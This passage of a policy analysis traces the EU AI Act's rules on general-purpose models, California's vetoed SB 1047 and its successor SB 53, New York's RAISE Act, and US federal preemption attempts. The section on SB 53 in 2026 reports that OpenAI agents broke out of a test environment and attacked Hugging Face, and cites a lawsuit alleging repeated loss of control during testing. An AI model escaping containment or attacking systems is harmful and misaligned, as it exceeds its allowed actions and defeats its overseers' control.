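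A model that poses "systemic risk" loses the exemption entirely. The law presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Commission can also add models trained with less computation if they have equivalent capabilities or effects, and it can change the threshold as methods and chips improve.

A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data:

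operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8 × 10²³ floating-point operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. The largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. That took roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the threshold, so the open-source exemption could not cover it. Only a handful of companies had models above the threshold at the end of 2024, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

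Developers of models above the threshold must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack (table in Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024).

| Issue | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Final act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duties on models | All foundation models | None, only codes of conduct | All general-purpose models |
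| Risk assessment and testing | All foundation models | No statutory duty | Models with systemic risk |
| Open-source models | Full duties | No statutory duty | Partial exemption, lost at systemic risk |

The three governments did not get their main demand, because the act regulates models as well as uses, but they did better on the details. The act did not require most models to undergo the testing that Parliament had wanted, and it let developers use a code of practice to show that they complied. The governments had also asked for no sanctions at first, and the Commission could not fine anyone until a year after the duties took effect in August 2025.

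Open-source developers gained a great deal compared with Article 28b, at least for smaller models. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) criticises the exemption, arguing that it makes the act less able to reduce risk because anyone can obtain an open model. The exemption does not cover the models that worry the safety movement most, if the threshold of 10²⁵ operations identifies those models reasonably well.

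### Did lobbying cause the changes?

The main evidence is the sequence of events. Mistral and Aleph Alpha asked their governments for help, and within months both governments were opposing rules the companies disliked. *Taxonomy to Regulation* concludes that the three countries acted "essentially to protect" these companies. French founders had unusual access to government. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes Stanislas Polu, founder of the AI company Dust, marvelling that he could say something one week and hear "the highest instance of the state" make an announcement based on it the next.

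Watchdogs have also obtained internal documents, but these are less helpful for understanding the November episode. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023) uses such documents to argue that American technology companies had spent years weakening the act's safety duties. It appeared before Parliament's vote, so it does not cover what three governments did afterwards. Verheecke's *Meeting between Werner Stengg and Mistral AI on the AI Act*, a successful request for documents, concerns a meeting on 1 March 2024, almost three months after the deal.

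National industrial policy is a strong rival to lobbying as an explanation. France and Germany wanted AI companies of their own and might have protected them without being lobbied. Mistral AI appeals to this wish in a policy paper that calls for demand for "homegrown AI" and European control of infrastructure. Lobbying is hard to separate from industrial policy when the lobbyist is a former minister who shares the government's aims. Italy's position is harder to explain by lobbying, since it had no start-up of comparable standing to protect.

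Mistral was not fully committed to European independence. *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reports that the company was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied for looser rules. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the talks had taken "some months of work". This suggests that Mistral's interests were partly those of any company seeking capital and customers, though it does little to explain why the governments helped.

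The governments may also have believed their argument for regulating uses, which matched the Commission's original design and predated Mistral. Computing power is also a crude measure of danger, as lawmakers conceded by letting the Commission revise the threshold. But a law that regulated only uses would have made the seller of a hiring tool responsible for flaws in a model it could not inspect. Many such sellers are start-ups, and they had reason to want duties on model developers. The joint paper therefore did more for start-ups that build models than for the far larger number that buy access to them.

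Lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha probably explains why France and Germany fought so hard so late in the negotiation, but it explains less of the final text. Negotiators had discussed separate tiers for ordinary and very powerful models in October, before the joint paper, and Parliament had accepted the idea of an open-source exemption in June. This pressure most likely helped make the rules for ordinary models lighter, but nobody can know what the negotiators would have agreed without it.

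### The code of practice and Meta's refusal

The act left much of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, was one of the chairs. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security (*Global AI Governance Overview*, 2025). The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

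Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, and so did Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the act.

Despite its refusal, Meta must still comply with the law. Under Article 53, a developer that does not follow the code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The code also drew criticism from the other side. A report by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that large technology companies had enjoyed "structural advantages" in the drafting and had lobbied to weaken the code, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. This complaint and Kaplan's could both be right, since companies can weaken a text without weakening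 it enough to satisfy Meta.

Signing does not create a legal presumption that a developer has complied. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, explains that only formal technical standards do. The Commission had not yet asked for any for general-purpose models.

### The digital omnibus and the rules now in force

In July 2025 the heads of several dozen European companies, including Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on both the model rules and the high-risk rules. The model rules took effect on schedule the next month. On 19 November the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a bill to simplify the act, proposed delaying the high-risk rules. Parliament approved an amended version, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), on 16 June 2026, and the Council approved it on 29 June.

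The final text of the omnibus (Council of the EU, 2026) postpones the rules for uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, now begin on 2 August 2028. The omnibus extends some relief for small companies to somewhat larger ones and softens the duty to train staff. But it bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and it gives more power to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It does not change the 10²⁵ threshold or the main duties on models.

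Industry had pressed for relief. Five American companies spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*, and Pouré's document request *Meetings with Mistral AI* lists two meetings between Mistral and commissioners or their staff in the month before the proposal. But the official reason for the delay, that technical standards were not ready, is also true. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026, so without a delay companies would have had to obey rules whose technical details did not exist.

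Some critics wanted the omnibus to go further. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", because the same demands will return when the delay ends.

By December 2026 the act worked almost the opposite way from what France, Germany and Italy had proposed three years earlier. The rules on models were enforceable, while most rules on high-risk uses were still a year or more away. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The European Commission says developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

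The Commission may struggle to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The omnibus calls for the Commission to hire enough permanent experts for the AI Office to do its work.

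## Why was California's SB 1047 vetoed, and what did later state laws keep?

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 on 7 February 2024. It would have let California sue an AI developer for damages if the developer's carelessness led to a catastrophe. The European Commission enforces the AI Act through inspections and fines, and the California bill would have added this power to sue. One of the bill's sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the group behind the extinction statement, so the bill was close to what the AI safety movement wanted. Both houses passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

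### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in its final text, applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure in Biden's order, at a cost of more than $100 million at market prices for computing. Anyone who retrained such a model took on a developer's duties if the retraining used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. A state agency could change the computing thresholds from 2027, but the dollar amounts could only rise with inflation, so officials could not have extended the law to cheap models.

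The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from an attack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight and did what would be a serious crime if a person did it.

Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan describing its tests and safeguards. It had to publish the plan with trade secrets removed. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release or use the model.

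SB 1047 would have required developers to have an independent auditor check their compliance every year from 2026, have a senior officer sign an annual statement of compliance, and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. It would also have required firms that rented out large computing clusters to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model.

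The bill would have let the attorney general sue over violations. Penalties could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, so a company that had spent $200 million on computing would have risked up to $20 million and then up to $60 million. These penalties applied only if the violation had harmed people or property or created an imminent threat to public safety. But the attorney general could also seek damages, and could ask a court to stop a violation before anyone was hurt.

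The whistleblower protection covered contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers as well as ordinary employees, and they could report a dangerous model even if their employer had broken no law.

### How the bill changed

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analysed the bill for a hearing on 2 April. That version would have set up a new state body to oversee frontier models. It had no dollar threshold and covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024, so it could have applied to much smaller companies as computing became cheaper. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, and Wiener added the $100 million threshold in June.

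The largest changes came in August. The Assembly's appropriations committee announced amendments on 15 August, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists revised versions on 19 and 22 August.

| Before August | After August | What the change removed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers certified compliance under penalty of perjury | A signed statement, with civil penalties only | The bill's only route to prison |
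| "Reasonable assurance" that a model would not enable critical harm | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk | A standard that critics read as a guarantee |
| Civil penalties possible before any harm | Penalties only after harm or an imminent threat | Fines for carelessness that had not yet hurt anyone |
| A new Frontier Model Division | A nine-member board in an existing agency | A separate regulator |
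| No dollar threshold for retraining a model | A $10 million threshold | Duties for most firms that adapt other companies' models |

The Assembly passed this version on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate accepted it the next day by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The safety movement had conceded a lot, but hardly any of the leading opponents changed sides.

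### Who was for it and who was against

Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator led the investors' campaign. Meta and Google sent letters of opposition in the summer, and OpenAI followed on 21 August, arguing that Congress should set the rules on national security. The Stanford academics Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li also opposed the bill. Li had founded World Labs, a start-up that Andreessen Horowitz had backed. Eight Californian Democrats in Congress opposed the bill too, an unusual intervention in state legislation according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, opposed it separately.

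Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, along with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies. So did Elon Musk, who ran an AI company that the bill would have covered.

In July Anthropic told legislators that it would support the bill only if they amended it. It wanted the state to punish developers for the harm they caused rather than police their precautions in advance, and it opposed the new regulator. After Wiener accepted several of its proposals, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain. This tentative endorsement undercut the claim that no company could work under such a law.

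### Three objections and the text

Y Combinator warned in an open letter of June 2024 that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how people would misuse their software. At that time the bill did require developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, which can carry a prison sentence in California. But perjury requires a false statement, so a developer who honestly described its precautions and then failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed it. The opponents were right on one small point. Californian law treats a flat assertion of something one does not know to be true as equivalent to a lie, so a cautious executive might have hesitated to sign a certificate about an unpredictable technology. After the August amendments, the bill contained no criminal penalty.

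The objection about open models was partly right. It usually concerned the shutdown duty, since a developer cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. Early versions of the bill were unclear about those copies. By the time Li warned in August that a "kill switch" would deter people from building on open models, Wiener had amended the duty to exclude copies outside the developer's control, and the final text makes that exclusion explicit.

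The duty to prevent critical harm was a more serious obstacle to open release. Publishing the weights of a model above the thresholds would probably have broken the law if someone could cheaply retrain the model to help build a biological weapon. The drafting left some doubt, because the final text, read literally, counted a retrained copy as a "derivative" of the original only if the retraining had cost more than $10 million. That excluded the cheaply retrained copies, which matter most. But the developer's tests still had to cover later modifications, so a court might well have ruled that publishing the weights broke the law.

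No open model had crossed the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations when Newsom vetoed it. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model had taken roughly a third of that. The bill's definition of critical harm also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, a version of the marginal-risk test that advocates of open weights had proposed. The bill would have restricted the release of some very capable future models, as it was meant to, without affecting existing ones.

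OpenAI also argued in its letter that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. But the bill's duties applied to any company that trained a covered model, wherever it had its headquarters. As Wiener pointed out, a developer that moved to Texas and kept its Californian customers would have gained nothing. A start-up that spent less than $100 million on a model had no duties under the bill. The objection had been stronger in the spring, before the bill had a dollar threshold. Some founders might still have left because they disliked the political mood, but nobody can test that because the bill was vetoed.

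### What the polls asked

Most Californians had probably never heard of SB 1047, so the polls largely measured how people reacted to a description of it. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, polled the state three times in July and August 2024 and found 59% to 70% support. Its question, which didn't mention any cost, described a law that would require safety tests for advanced AI and make developers liable for a catastrophe if they had not taken appropriate precautions.

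The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favour and 46% against in its poll. In its question, the Chamber told respondents that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they did not follow orders from state bureaucrats, and that some people expected companies to move jobs out of the state.

The institute's question fairly summarised one side of the case. The chamber's question was wrong about the bill, which exempted nearly every small start-up. After the veto, Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, issued a press release titled *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support for Accountability* (2024). The title overstates what these polls can show, though Californians do seem to have liked the general idea.

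### Newsom's reasons

In the veto message, Newsom (2024) mainly objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. Newsom wrote that smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". The message did not repeat any of the three objections about jail, open models and companies leaving. Newsom's criticism implies that the bill covered too few developers, whereas the investors had complained that it would burden too many.

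Newsom came closer to the opponents' position when he objected that the bill ignored how people used a model. It would have applied strict standards to a large system even for "the most basic functions", whether or not someone had deployed it in a high-risk setting. France, Germany and Italy had made the same argument in Brussels. But Newsom rejected the view that California should leave the subject to Congress, and agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

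The point about small models was good. Four months after the veto, DeepSeek released R1, built on a model whose final training run had used about 3% of the bill's computing threshold. But it is hard to believe this was the decisive reason, because a year later Newsom signed a law that had the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and also excluded companies with modest revenue. He may have minded a badly placed threshold less because that law's duties were light. Twelve days before the veto, he had also told a technology conference in San Francisco that he worried the bill would have a chilling effect, particularly on open-source developers. The bill's opponents made the same argument, but Newsom left it out of his official message.

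The chamber's *CalChamber Statement on Governor's Veto* (CalChamber, 2024) thanked Newsom and said the bill would have stifled innovation. None of this proves that lobbying caused the veto. Newsom had national ambitions, and his state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he had reasons for caution even without lobbying. But the bill's opponents, especially the members of Congress from his own party, had made a veto easier to defend politically.

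### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act kept

After the veto, Newsom convened a frontier-model working group that Li helped lead. In its final report, in June 2025, the group recommended transparency, and Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, to follow that recommendation. The bill required large developers to publish how they address catastrophic risk but set no standard for how they must address it.

Legislators scaled back SB 53 further before passing it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists thirteen late changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which reproduces successive versions of the bill, shows that they also removed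 a requirement to hire auditors from 2030. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

New York's RAISE Act took a similar path. Its sponsors included Alex Bores, a state assembly member whom the industry later targeted with election spending. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed penalties of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after the legislature agreed to amendments replacing much of the text with California's approach.

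| Duty in SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Covers models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Changed: full duties only above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in company revenue | Changed in the same way |
| Written and published safety plan | Kept | Kept |
| No release at unreasonable risk | Dropped | Dropped |
| Ability to shut the model down | Dropped | Dropped |
| Yearly independent audit | Dropped | Dropped |
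| Incident reports within 72 hours | Weakened: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Kept |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Weakened: only employees who work on risk | Dropped |
| Penalties of 10–30% of computing cost, plus damages | Weakened: up to $1 million | Weakened: up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| State board for frontier models | Dropped | Weakened: an office in the financial regulator |
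| Identity checks on large computing customers | Dropped | Dropped |
| Plan for a public computing cluster | Kept | Never included |

SB 53 also added a duty for large developers to publish a report on each new frontier model and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's emergency services office a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. This last duty matters because companies often use their most capable models internally long before they sell them.

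SB 53 requires a developer to follow the safety plan it publishes. The developer can choose modest promises, but the state can fine it for breaking them. The developer can also revise the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, blamed industry lobbying for the law's weaknesses. A later investigation, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), found that late amendments had narrowed who could use the protections. A programmer who noticed a danger but had no official responsibility for risk would not qualify, whereas SB 1047 would have covered even an unpaid adviser on risk.

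### Why some opponents accepted disclosure

Disclosure required little new work from the largest developers. They had already promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks, and most issued a technical report with each new model. SB 53 accepts such a report as compliance if it contains the required information. A legal duty also benefited Anthropic, which supported the bill, because competitors could not quietly stop publishing.

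Liability is much harder to budget for. Under SB 1047, a court would have decided after a disaster whether the developer had taken reasonable care with a technology that had few settled standards of care, and damages had no upper limit. SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation, a small amount for a company with $500 million in revenue. This difference helps explain why large firms opposed SB 1047 but could accept SB 53.

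The new law also suited companies that wanted a single national standard. It stops Californian cities and counties from making their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models, and lets the state's emergency services office recognise federal rules that meet certain conditions. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, praised this path towards federal harmonisation after Newsom signed the law. Newsom described the law as a blueprint for other states while there was no federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. By then Republicans in Washington were trying to override such state laws, and the industry could more easily accept a light law as a model for Congress.

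The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, still opposed the bill in September 2025, and the California Chamber of Commerce wanted further amendments. After Newsom signed it, a16z said the law had some thoughtful provisions for start-ups but objected that it regulated how companies develop AI. The firm opposed such regulation on principle, even though this law cost its start-ups almost nothing.

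### The laws in 2026

Only SB 53 has a record so far, because New York's amended act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026. Within six weeks, in the first public allegation, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September the Midas Project also said OpenAI had promised risk assessments covering loss of control and had not published them for its newest models. These are only allegations, but critics would have had no law to cite if OpenAI's commitments had been purely voluntary.

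SB 53 failed in a more important case in July, ten months after it passed, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. This was one of the most serious losses of control yet known, but Pho reports that the state found it below the law's threshold for reporting. The law counts loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The law is this narrow because legislators, to satisfy opponents, limited several kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to the Assembly committee's list of late changes.

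SB 1047 would probably have required a report. Its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in a way that no user had requested, or a critical failure of technical controls, if either demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed that the risk had increased, but this would have been difficult to argue about what the state later described as hundreds of agents carrying out a cyberattack for two and a half days. To obtain penalties, the attorney general would still have needed to show that OpenAI had violated one of the bill's duties. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill.

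In August, OpenAI urged California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). State legislators questioned AI executives at a hearing in October and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards (Leathley 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that the details of such a law will matter beyond California. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who contributed to the report, had helped lead the working group behind SB 53.

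Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September and sued the company on 16 November, without waiting for new legislation. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI tested models without proper oversight even though it knew they were dangerous, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. It also says the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, as Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI*.

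If the suit succeeds, a court will order OpenAI to change how it tests models and may also order it to pay money. California would then have imposed a form of liability after all, under laws that give developers much less guidance than SB 1047 would have on what counts as reasonable care.

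## How far did accelerationist ideas become US federal policy?

When Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, several people who had argued against such laws were working for President Trump. They wanted to stop states from regulating AI and to limit regulation by Congress, and they made good progress in 2025. But in 2026 the administration began deciding when American companies could release their best models, which was closer to licensing than anything Biden had ordered.

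### Investors in office

Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump in July 2024, the month the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous" executive order on AI. After the election Trump made David Sacks his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, a post usually called "czar". Sacks, an investor, had co-founded Craft Ventures in 2017. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at a16z, became senior policy adviser on AI. Vice President JD Vance had also been a venture capitalist, and Andreessen had invested in his fund. These men brought the investors' ideas about start-ups and national strength to Washington, but not Verdon's ideas about physics.

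Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the requirement to report very large training runs. He had promised the repeal in December 2023, a year before he appointed Sacks or Krishnan, so neither can take much credit for it. On 23 January he signed a replacement, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It credited American success to free markets and entrepreneurial spirit, called for AI systems without "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and gave officials 180 days to write an action plan.

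Vice President Vance explained the new policy to foreign heads of government in Paris on 11 February, at the latest of the summits that had begun at Bletchley Park. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He also warned that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the incumbent. This is the central argument of a16z's *Little Tech Agenda*. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration.

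In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Biden administration had announced the institute, which tests AI models, around the time of the Bletchley summit. Lutnick said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Yet the centre kept testing how useful models were for cyberattacks and for making biological and chemical weapons. If the administration had been determined to get rid of the safety movement's work, it could have closed the centre.

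### The Action Plan and its wording

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Krishnan helped to shape the plan, according to *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026). The plan supports open weights for the same reasons the 2023 coalition gave: independence from closed suppliers, control of sensitive data and the needs of academic research. It adds that open models have "geostrategic value" because they may become global standards, and that the federal government should create "a supportive environment" for them but leave release decisions to each developer.

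The Action Plan's support for open weights was less of a reversal than it looked. A year earlier, Biden's Commerce Department had advised against restricting them, though it wanted to keep monitoring for danger. The Action Plan went further by encouraging them, but as the legal journal Just Security pointed out, the executive branch has few resources and little influence in the area.

Other parts of the plan also match what investors had asked for. The plan warned against smothering AI in state or federal bureaucracy "at this early stage", and proposed steering federal AI money away from states with "burdensome" AI regulations. a16z and Microsoft had warned about the cost of bureaucracy in a joint statement in November 2024. Trump's executive order of December 2025 was the closest match. It said that a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" makes compliance harder, "particularly for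 start-ups". The American Innovators Network also used the word "patchwork" about the RAISE Act that month. The order also said that some state laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce beyond the state's borders, a legal theory on which a16z had published an essay in September.

Shared wording is weak evidence of borrowing when the wording is common, and business lobbies had complained for years about a "patchwork" of state privacy laws. The concern for start-ups is stronger evidence, because the state laws mostly exempt small companies, so a complaint about them would more obviously have focused on large ones. But officials who had worked in venture capital probably didn't need a lobbyist to give them the phrase.

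The Action Plan contains much that no accelerationist had asked for. It backs research into how models work internally and how to control them, calls for CAISI to assess frontier models for national security risks, and recommends screening orders of synthetic DNA. Just Security found that some AI safety advocates gave many of the recommendations qualified support. The administration wanted to use AI, while the founders of e/acc had wanted the state to leave it alone. The law firm Skadden (2025) described the federal government as the driving force behind AI's development, using permits, procurement and export controls as well as deregulation. Trump also signed an order against "woke AI" the day the plan was released, setting conditions on the answers that models sold to the government may give.

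### How preemption works

State law is preempted only when a federal law overrides it. The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, so when Congress writes that a statute overrides state laws on a subject, state officials can no longer enforce them. Courts sometimes find preemption where Congress wrote nothing about it, either because federal rules cover the whole subject or because nobody could obey both state and federal law at once.

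The effect of overriding state law depends on what replaces it. SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety plan. If Congress overrode the states with its own disclosure rule, developers would publish one federal plan instead of several state ones. A moratorium would forbid states to enforce their laws without replacing them, so developers would not have to publish a plan at all. Investors usually described their aim as a single national standard, but the first bill they supported was a moratorium.

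A president can't preempt state law on his own, since executive orders instruct only federal agencies. He can tell the Justice Department to sue a state, or he can try to withhold federal funding, but both are slower and less certain than a statute.

### From a moratorium to an executive order

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation into the bill that carried Trump's tax cuts. The House passed the bill by one vote. Because the Senate was using a budget procedure that excludes matters unrelated to money, Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband grants. He and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, then agreed on a five-year version that exempted some laws on children and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. Blackburn withdrew from the deal within about a day. On 1 July the Senate struck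 the moratorium from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

The margin overstates the opposition to the moratorium. Once the compromise collapsed, the moratorium was certain to lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The margin still did lasting damage because opponents could cite it against every later attempt.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to preempt state AI laws through the annual defence bill. Congress nearly always passes this bill, and members who dislike an unpopular measure attached to it may not want to vote against soldiers' pay. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that the leaders were circulating new language, and Trump demanded "one Federal Standard". But the same people raised the same objections as before, and in December the leaders left preemption out of the bill.

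Trump instead signed an executive order on 11 December. Reporters had obtained a draft in November, and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that the White House delayed and revised it amid opposition in Congress, including from Republicans. In the final version, Trump asked for a federal law that would override state laws except on some subjects, including child protection.

The order's main provisions directed the attorney general to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most onerous, so that agencies could withhold some grants from the states on the list. The Justice Department could already take states to court, so the order gave the attorney general a specialised staff and an instruction to sue, although Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2025) describes it as giving her the power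 to do so. Her lawyers would also need a legal ground, and the argument about interstate commerce had become harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld Californian rules on pork even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states.

Using federal funding as leverage also had a legal weakness. Congress may attach conditions to grants if it states them clearly, but a president has much less freedom to add conditions that Congress never approved. Orrick points out that these restrictions resembled the ones Congress had declined to enact that summer, which states' lawyers would raise early in any challenge. Another law firm, DWT (2025), thought the states were certain to challenge any concrete step the administration took.

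A threat of litigation can discourage a legislature even if no case succeeds. New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act days after the order, although pressure from Washington may have contributed to the weaker text she accepted. In the autumn of 2026, almost a year after the order, California continued to apply SB 53, the best-known state safety law.

### Why conservatives split

Most of the effective resistance to preemption came from Trump's own party. Senator Marsha Blackburn represented Tennessee, where musicians had won a state law against AI imitations of their voices. She wanted Congress to pass protections for children and privacy before it overrode the states' protections, though she did not object to preemption in principle.

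Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a representative from Georgia, had voted for the House bill without noticing the moratorium. She said afterwards that she would have voted against it, because nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years and restricting the states for that long was dangerous. Arkansas's governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, led 17 Republican governors in opposing the moratorium and defending the right of states to protect their citizens. Several of them had signed AI laws. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, called preemption a subsidy to big technology companies and said it would stop states from dealing with censorship of political speech, apps that prey on children, theft of creative work, and data centres that consume local power and water.

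Senator Josh Hawley had joined Blumenthal in proposing licensing in 2023 and still distrusted the large companies. Steve Bannon, the broadcaster and former Trump strategist, attacked the investors around Trump as an oligarchy and in October 2025 signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on building superintelligence. Both men shared some of the safety movement's fears about advanced AI. The others mostly wanted to protect children, artists and the authority of their states, so their alliance with the safety movement on this vote might not extend to later ones.

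Supporters of preemption could also cite a conservative principle, since the Constitution gives Congress authority over commerce between states. A Texan company that sells software nationally has some reason to resent California's rules. Cruz and Sacks added that fifty sets of rules would help China. But a moratorium required conservatives to take power from Republican governors and leave it unused in Washington, for the benefit of an industry that many of their voters disliked. The investors had far more allies among the party's leaders than among its state officials.

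### The rising price of preemption

Congress returned to the subject in 2026. The White House issued a legislative framework in March, and in June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a tougher draft that would also have overridden state AI laws, but would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

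| Attempt | Effect on state AI laws | What the federal government would do instead | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, summer 2025 | Most unenforceable for ten years | Nothing | Senate struck it, 99–1 |
| Defence bill, autumn 2025 | Overridden | Leaders settled on no text | Left out |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and loss of grants | Ask Congress for a law | SB 53 still applied in autumn 2026 |
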